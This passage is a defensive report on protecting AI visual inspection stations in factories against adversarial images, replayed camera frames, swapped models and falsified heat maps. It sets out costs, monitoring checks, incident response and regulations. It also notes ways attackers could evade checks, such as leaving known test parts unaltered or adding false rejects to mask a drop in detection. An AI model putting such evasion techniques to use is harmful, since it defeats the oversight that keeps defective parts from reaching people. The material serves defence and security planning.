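The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In it, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that it could make mistakes. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the model suspected a defect.

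| Measure | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heat map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct model verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | Not applicable |
| Wrong model verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | Not applicable |
| Time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | Not given |

Heat maps clearly helped the workers and didn't slow them down. Workers who saw only the score caught fewer defects than the model did alone, partly because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. So adding a person to the station doesn't automatically make it safer.

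The experiment didn't involve an attack, and the heat maps were genuine. The published rates imply that the model missed two defects and flagged three good boards, so it was wrong about only five of the 200 images. The figures for overruling wrong verdicts therefore rest on very few images. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, which may have kept them more alert.

In a second experiment that also calls for caution, Senoner and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 113 radiologists. Those given heat maps overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong verdicts, while those given only a score overruled 57.7%. The rates again imply about five wrong verdicts. The heat maps improved overall accuracy but didn't help the radiologists catch the model's mistakes.

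A worker who looks carefully at an adversarial image may see the defect despite a high score. But if the attacker replays an earlier image or edits the image to hide the defect, the picture, the score and the heat map all support the false verdict.

The Siemens workers also looked at every image. Workers at a station that shows them only flagged parts would never see the 70 escapes in the example with 30% detection. Reviewing all 10,000 images at five seconds each would take about 14 hours a day. On the conveyor with 200 parts a minute, the same review would need about 17 people working at once. Most factories could review only a random sample of passed parts, which helps them discover an attack but doesn't stop most escapes.

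### Attacks on the explanations that workers see

The software calculates the heat map from the same image as the score, so the heat map isn't independent evidence that the score is right. Many anomaly detectors derive the score from the heat map, so an altered image that lowers the score will usually remove the warning colours too. An attacker with administrator rights on the PC could also display a false heat map.

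Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can make explanations misleading. They also cite an earlier study in which participants saw both genuine and deliberately biased explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points in that study, while in the Siemens experiment they raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and defective boards, by 7.7 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased explanations reduced people's trust, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm a false heat map would do at an inspection station.

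Explanations can also help an attacker prepare. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, tested attacks on several kinds of system, including industrial vision, and found that explanations reduce an attacker's uncertainty and help guide changes to the input. At an inspection station, saved heat maps could show an attacker which areas of the part most affect the model's decision, and therefore where to concentrate. Factories should restrict access to saved heat maps as they do for scores and the model file, but workers can still benefit from seeing them.

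A factory can test its workers by mixing altered images into a practice session away from production. The software should calculate each heat map from the altered image, because a heat map of the original image would make the task too easy. The tester should record misses separately for adversarial images, edited images and replays. If workers miss the replays, the factory needs a check on the part itself.

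### What escapes, scrap and stoppages cost

Piovano, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Automated quality control by AI-driven visual inspection techniques*, give a formula for the cost of inspection errors, which they developed at the Polytechnic University of Turin for a bakery that makes crackers. With the two kinds of defect combined, it is:

cost = good parts rejected × scrap cost + escapes × cost per escape + hours lost × cost per hour

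They set unit costs for a high-volume producer, a premium brand and a small firm with limited resources. The table applies those costs to the station with 10,000 parts a day and treats every escape as a safety defect, which for the bakery means an over-baked cracker.

| | High volume | Premium brand | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a good part scrapped | €0.01 | €0.05 | €0.02 |
| Cost of an escape | €1 | €5 | €2 |
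| Cost of an hour's stoppage | €500 | €200 | €100 |
| Normal day | €6 | €30 | €12 |
| Day with 30% detection | €71 | €355 | €142 |
| Day with 30% of good parts rejected | €35 | €174 | €69 |
| Normal day plus a one-hour stoppage | €506 | €230 | €112 |

A one-hour stoppage costs the high-volume producer about seven times as much as a day of poor detection, but the day of poor detection costs more for the premium brand and the small firm. The same attack can therefore deserve different priorities at two factories with identical stations.

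The amounts are small because crackers are cheap, and they depend on assumed unit costs. In all three cases, an escape costs 100 times as much as a scrapped part. Piovano and colleagues base their costs partly on the "1–10–100" rule of thumb, under which a defect costs about ten times as much at each later stage. A faulty car part that injures somebody could cost far more than 100 times its price. Factories should use their own figures, including the cost of finding escapes after an attack. To find the 70 defective parts in the example, staff would have to re-inspect all 9,871 parts that passed, which would take almost 14 hours at five seconds each.

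In the bakery study, Piovano and colleagues also blurred and skewed images to imitate two ordinary disturbances, vibration and a dirty lens. The model's average precision hardly changed, but false rejects rose from four to eight, and the share of over-baked crackers that it passed as normal rose from 20% to 23%. The test set had only 40 images, so these changes are uncertain.

Speed was a problem only for the high-volume producer, whose line needed 50 crackers a second when the model handled about 42. By the formula, a batch of 100,000 would take about six minutes longer and cost an extra €53. Piovano and colleagues report a total of €2,433 for that batch and emphasise the cost of delay, but their totals are hard to reproduce, so the formula is more useful. With the same error rates, the small firm's batch should cost at most 16% as much as the premium brand's, or about €471, but they report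 €747.

A factory can also use these costs to choose between failing open and stopping the line. Stopping is cheaper when:

cost of an escape > cost of a stopped hour ÷ defective parts normally caught per hour

If 1% of the crackers on the high-volume line are defective and the station normally catches 95% of them, it catches 1,710 an hour at full speed. Stopping the line is cheaper than running it if each escape costs more than €0.29. An over-baked cracker that escapes costs €1, so the line should stop. A cracked one costs €0.05, so the line should keep running if cracks are the only concern. A factory that inspects for both defects has to add up their costs. It should also stop for any defect that could seriously hurt somebody, whatever the formula gives.

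A stopped hour can cost far more when other companies depend on the factory. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the start of September 2025 and began restarting production only in early October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The attack did not start in visual inspection, and the estimate includes losses at suppliers and dealers, so it doesn't show what one stopped station would cost. But if every part must pass through a single station that fails closed, an attack on that station can stop the whole line, and customers without spare stock may soon have to stop too.

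## Protecting the station and recovering from an attack

Once a factory knows what an escape or an hour of downtime would cost, it can decide how much to spend on protection. The table lists six measures, starting with those that usually stop the most attacks for the least money. The costs are rough estimates for one station.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
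| Separate the inspection network | Floods, false images and camera takeovers from elsewhere in the factory | An attacker on the industrial PC or an engineer's laptop | Low: a firewall, a spare network port and a short stoppage |
| Limit remote access | Misuse of a supplier's account outside approved sessions | An attacker who connects during a session | Low: slower help from the supplier |
| Add a watchdog to the PLC | Parts that pass without a valid verdict | A false verdict that arrives on time | Low, unless the line needs a holding lane |
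| Cap traffic and computing time | Moderate floods and latency attacks | A flood that fills the link before it reaches the cap | Low: settings and a load test |
| Sign the model and its settings | A swapped model, threshold or reference image | An attacker with administrator rights who turns off the check | Medium: an extra step for every update |
| Authenticate the camera | Replayed or altered images on the link | Tampering with the scene, the camera or the PC | High: often new cameras or extra hardware |

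Authentication ranks last only because of its cost, and it should rank higher if the camera has to share a network with other equipment. At most stations, adversarial training and tamper screening rank below all six measures, because someone who can alter an image can usually replace it.

### Separating the network and limiting remote access

The simplest way to separate a camera is to give it its own cable to the PC. If the PC doesn't forward traffic between its network ports, other devices can't flood the camera or insert images into its stream. This also protects cameras that will never be patched. An attacker then has to take over the PC first, so a firewall should admit only traffic from the PLC and the few servers the station needs. A smart camera has no separate PC, so it needs the firewall directly in front of it.

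In September 2023, the US standards agency NIST published its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which applies the same idea to whole factories. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment. The guide recommends dividing the network into zones and placing a buffer network between production and the office. It also describes a separate login server for production, which would keep an attacker who controls the office accounts from using them to log on to the industrial PC.

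When results or images must leave the station, the PC should send them out, so no outside computer needs permission to connect in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) encourages this design for AI systems in general.

NIST advises factories to allow remote access only for a business need, start the connection from inside, and consider a timer that ends it. It also suggests labelling the remote access equipment so that operators can disconnect it quickly. With these limits, a supplier who needs two hours a month would have access about 0.3% of the time. Someone who had stolen the supplier's password would have to wait for a session, when staff should be watching.

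### A watchdog for late and missing verdicts

A watchdog in the PLC accepts a verdict only if it arrives on time and belongs to the part at the gate. The PLC numbers each part when the trigger fires, and the PC returns that number with the verdict. The PLC then follows four rules:

1. A part moves on only after a "pass" with its own number.
2. The PLC deletes each verdict after using it, so it can't repeat the last one.
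3. A verdict that misses the deadline counts as missing.
4. A verdict that arrives impossibly early counts as false. On the imagined conveyor, the exposure ends 45 ms after the trigger, so a verdict at 20 ms can't be about that part.

A station that signals "pass" over a single wire would need a data connection to the PLC to return a number. The watchdog also can't detect a wrong verdict that arrives on time.

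CISA recommends deciding in advance when to stop using an AI system and return to ordinary automation or manual work. An inspection station could, for example, switch after ten missing verdicts in a row.

The limits on traffic and computing time should be based on the load test. If the station meets its deadlines with other traffic at 30% of link capacity, the switch can discard any excess before it reaches the PC.

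### Signing files and authenticating images

A digital signature lets software check that a file comes from the holder of a private key and that nobody has changed it since. The factory should sign the model together with its thresholds, rules, image-processing settings and reference images, and keep the private key off the station. Each signed package also needs a version number that can only go up, so that an attacker can't install an old, weaker model whose signature is still valid. An administrator on the PC could switch off the signature check, so a second computer should regularly compare the files with their recorded hashes, short fingerprints that change when a file changes.

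Hashes are less useful for images. ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on an industrial security group's blog, recommends hashing image sets and keeping raw frames on write-once storage. That reveals later changes to the images, but if the attacker has already replaced an image on the camera link, the PC will record the hash of the false image.

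To catch that replacement, the camera itself has to vouch for the image. It can do so with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a device with the secret key can calculate:

tag = MAC(secret key, part number and image)

The PC recalculates the tag and rejects the image if the two tags differ. Including the part number in the calculation prevents replay attacks, because an old image carries the tag for an old part. At 500 megabytes a second, each calculation takes 4 ms for a two-megabyte image, so the two use 8 of the imagined station's 380 spare milliseconds. A camera with a slow processor might need much longer.

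Most factories can't simply switch on authentication. NIST notes that many sensors and their protocols don't support it, so attackers could replay, modify or spoof data. It advises factories to decide, based on risk, where to add other ways of detecting incorrect data. For a GigE Vision camera, a factory can usually replace the camera, put an encryption device at each end of the cable, or use weaker checks such as a random frame width.

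### Checks that don't rely on the model

All these protections can fail without anyone noticing, so the factory also needs evidence from the parts themselves.

The most efficient check is to send parts with known defects through the station at unpredictable times. The chance of exposing an attack is:

chance of exposure = 1 − (share of test parts still rejected)^(number of test parts)

If an attack has cut the detection rate from 95% to 30%, as in the earlier example, three test parts have a 97% chance of exposing it. If the attack lets through only one defective part in ten, the factory would need 29 test parts for a 95% chance of exposing it.

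The test parts should have the faintest defects that the station still rejects every time. The station could miss fainter defects even without an attack, which would cause false alarms, while obvious ones might not reveal an adversarial attack that hides only small flaws. The test schedule should be kept off the industrial PC, because an attacker who knows which part is a test can leave its image unaltered. Staff also need a way to recover a test part that passes, such as a tag on its underside and a separate reader further down the line. They can test for false rejects in the same way, using known good parts.

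A second sensor can check every part. ISAGCA suggests comparing the camera's result with torque, pressure, barcode or radio-tag readings. The sensor has to be able to detect the defect in question. A scale may detect a missing component but not a scratch, and a barcode only identifies the part. The sensor should also report directly to the PLC, because an attacker on the industrial PC could falsify both readings. If a sensor independently caught 60% of defects, it would reduce the 70 daily escapes in the example to 28.

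Control charts track a measurement and raise an alarm when it moves outside its normal range. They cost almost nothing because the station already counts rejects. CISA lists this kind of statistical process control as a way to monitor AI output, though its example is about maintenance predictions.

A simple chart of single batches works poorly here. In every 1,000 parts, the example station normally rejects 19.4, against 12.9 during the attack. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, the chart would flag an attacked batch only about 3% of the time. A cumulative chart adds up small shortfalls instead:

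new total = old total + expected rejects − allowance − actual rejects

The total returns to zero whenever it would become negative. The allowance is 3.25, half the drop that the factory wants to detect. With an alarm threshold of 17.5, the chart would detect the attack after about six batches on average and raise fewer than one false alarm in 2,000 batches. About 42 defective parts would escape during those six batches, which take half an hour on the imagined conveyor but more than 14 hours at the slower station. A second total in the opposite direction detects a rise in false rejects, and a third chart should track late and missing verdicts.

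Sampling passed parts by hand takes the most work. During the attack, about 0.7% of passed parts are defective, so a worker has to check about 420 to have a 95% chance of finding one. That takes 35 minutes at five seconds each. Even on a normal day, a sample that size contains a defective part about one time in five. Hand sampling is still worth doing occasionally, because an attacker can't know which parts the worker will pick and it can reveal kinds of defect that the test parts don't include.

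| Check | Replayed image of a good part | Adversarial image that hides a defect | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad parts | Yes, if the attacker replaces the test part's image too | Yes, if the attack works on the test part's defect | Only if it affects a test part |
| Known good parts | No | No | Only if it affects a test part |
| Second sensor with its own link to the PLC | Yes, for defects it can measure | Yes, for defects it can measure | Yes, it can still judge the part |
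| Control chart of rejects | Yes, after enough parts | Yes, after enough parts, unless the attacker adds false rejects | Only if the number of rejects changes |
| Control chart of late and missing verdicts | No | No | Yes |
| Hand sampling of passed parts | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly | Only if defective parts pass uninspected |

A reasonable minimum is to run a few known bad parts through the station every hour and to use both charts and the watchdog. A second sensor is worth its cost mainly where a missed defect could injure somebody.

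### What to do when a check fails

A failed check may have an ordinary cause, such as a dirty lens, rather than an attack. The first steps should be the same either way, because waiting for proof lets more parts through.

1. **Stop or slow the line.** If production has to continue, staff inspect by hand at whatever speed they can manage. They disconnect the station from other networks but leave the PC running, because its memory may hold evidence.
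2. **Quarantine the parts.** This covers everything since the last trusted check, including the reject bin, which may hold good parts.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the raw images, the model and its settings, and the logs of the PC, PLC, camera and network switch.
4. **Restore the station.** Staff reinstall the PC and camera from backups that predate the first sign of trouble, and change the passwords.
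5. **Re-inspect and restart.** The restored station has to pass its tests before it judges the quarantined parts.

*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide for manufacturers, demonstrates much of this on a model production system. In one of its three scenarios, an attacker compromises an operator's control screen. The responders unplug the outside connection, isolate the screen and save snapshots of the virtual machines. They search for other copies of the malicious file by its hash, then restore the screen from a backup on storage that nobody can alter. The other two scenarios cover stolen data and unauthorised commands to a controller. None of the three involves a camera or a trained model, so a factory has to add the quarantine and the re-inspection itself.

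The saved images can help identify the attack if staff can match each one to its part. Staff photograph a suspect part again with a trusted camera. If the part has a scratch that the saved image doesn't show, somebody probably replaced or edited the image. If the saved image shows the scratch, staff run the image through a trusted copy of the model. A "reject" from the copy suggests that the model, threshold or verdict was changed at the station. A "pass" suggests an adversarial image or an ordinary weakness of the model.

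Saving every image takes 20 gigabytes a day at the slower station and about four terabytes a week on the conveyor. The copies should go to another computer, because an attacker on the PC could delete them. The clocks on different devices also have to agree, which NIST calls critical for comparing their logs.

Staff should be as suspicious of backups as of the station, because restoring one of the altered camera backups that Nozomi warns about would bring the attack back. NIST recommends several layers of backups and regular practice in restoring them. After restoring a station, staff can run a stored set of images through it and compare the scores with those recorded when the factory approved the station.

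### How many parts to quarantine

The size of the quarantine depends mainly on the time between checks:

parts to quarantine = parts per minute × (minutes between checks + minutes until the line stops)

The table assumes that the line stops five minutes after a failed check and that re-inspection takes five seconds per part.

| Time between checks | Slower station, 10,000 parts a day | Time to re-inspect | Conveyor, 200 parts a minute | Time to re-inspect |
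|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 139 parts | 12 minutes | 4,000 parts | 5.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 451 parts | 38 minutes | 13,000 parts | 18 hours |
| 8 hours | 3,368 parts | 4.7 hours | 97,000 parts | 135 hours |
| 24 hours | 10,035 parts | 14 hours | 289,000 parts | 401 hours |

On the conveyor, even an hourly check leaves 13,000 parts to re-inspect, which would take one person 18 hours. A restored station could re-inspect them in 65 minutes.

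If staff run a check at a random time in each hour, two consecutive checks can be almost two hours apart, so the factory should plan for a gap of two hours rather than one.

The station may also have passed its last check by luck, since an attacked station that still detects 30% of defects will reject a single test part 30% of the time. To be 95% sure of reaching a point before the attack began, the factory would have to go back three checks. With hourly checks, that means 1,285 parts at the slower station instead of 451. Testing three parts at each check avoids this. Even three parts per check are too few against an attacker who lets through only one defective part in ten, and the saved images may then be the only way to find out when the attack started.

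If suspect parts have already left the factory, they have to be recalled rather than quarantined. The factory can avoid most recalls by shipping each batch only after the station has passed its next check. This requires holding about as much stock as the factory produces between checks, which is easy with hourly checks but expensive with daily ones.

### What standards and laws require

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial control systems. Factories that follow it group equipment into zones and control the connections between them. It is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The series defines four levels of protection based on the attacker's skill and resources. Because AI agents have lowered the skill an attacker needs, a factory may want to choose a higher level than before. One requirement is that outputs go to a predetermined state when an attack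 prevents normal operation, and the PLC watchdog does this. The main technical parts date from 2013 and 2019 and don't cover how a trained model responds to altered images.

NIST's guide is also voluntary. Its advice on replayed sensor data fits cameras well, but the guide contains no test for an inspection model. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning for the next edition. NIST's separate taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last updated in 2025, gives standard names to attacks such as poisoning and evasion, which covers adversarial images. The taxonomy is useful for writing a threat list or a test contract, but it sets no pass marks.

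The closest government guidance on this subject is CISA's, which nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, define a known good state, and plan how to bypass the system when it fails. These measures suit an inspection station, but the guidance is voluntary and mentions adversarial inputs only briefly. Its quality control example concerns equipment faults, not pictures of parts. CISA also points out that current AI standards mostly address office IT.

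The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places binding duties on manufacturers. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, and the whole Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Act will then also require them to protect the integrity of data and limit the effects of denial-of-service attacks, as far as their own risk assessment calls for it. Cameras sold before December 2027 fall under the reporting duties but are mostly exempt from the rest, so the Act won't fix the equipment that factories already have. It also sets no limit on how often a model may misjudge an altered image.

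The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French workplace safety body. Control systems will have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation, and losing the network connection must not create one either. These duties protect people around the machine, so they would cover a reject arm that moves unexpectedly but probably not a defective part that passes inspection. A broader duty requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration. Buyers should ask whether that record includes changes to the model and the threshold.

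The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples as a threat, but only for high-risk systems, and most inspection models will fall outside that group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that checks printed logos is clearly exempt, but one that checks brake parts is harder to classify, because a missed crack could injure somebody even though the model is not part of the brake. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, for high-risk AI in machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028.

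A station could therefore meet all these rules and still pass every defective part during a replay attack, so the factory has to set its own conditions for the model's verdicts.

### When a station is ready

A factory can consider a station ready when it has evidence that the station meets each condition in the table. The numbers are starting points, and a station whose missed defects could injure people needs stricter ones.

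| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only listed devices and people can reach the camera and the PC | An assessor has traced every cable and account, and has tried to connect from the office network and the supplier's account |
| The station detects false images | It raised an alarm for all of 300 replayed images in an isolated test |
| The model withstands small changes | The escape success rate at four brightness levels is below the factory's limit, using attacks designed for this model and its defences |
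| Verdicts arrive on time under load | 3,000 parts in a row met the deadline at the required load, in several runs |
| No part passes without a valid verdict | Staff unplugged the camera, stopped the software and froze the last verdict, and the PLC held back every affected part |
| Independent checks work without the PC | Known bad parts exposed a simulated attack within the planned interval |
| The factory can contain an escape | Parts stay in the building until the next passed check, and staff can re-inspect a full quarantine within one shift |
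| Staff can recover the station | They have restored it from a protected backup within the time allowed, and it gave the expected scores on stored images |
| Somebody can stop the line | A named person on every shift has the authority to do so without asking |

Some stations will fail a condition that the factory can't afford to meet. For example, replacing an older camera that accepts replayed images may cost more than the parts are worth. The factory can still approve the station if another check would expose the attack before any parts leave the building and the person responsible for quality accepts the remaining risk in writing. If no such check exists, workers should inspect the parts by hand.

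The approval applies only to the configuration that the factory tested. The factory needs to repeat the relevant tests if it speeds up the belt or introduces a new model, threshold, camera firmware or supplier connection.
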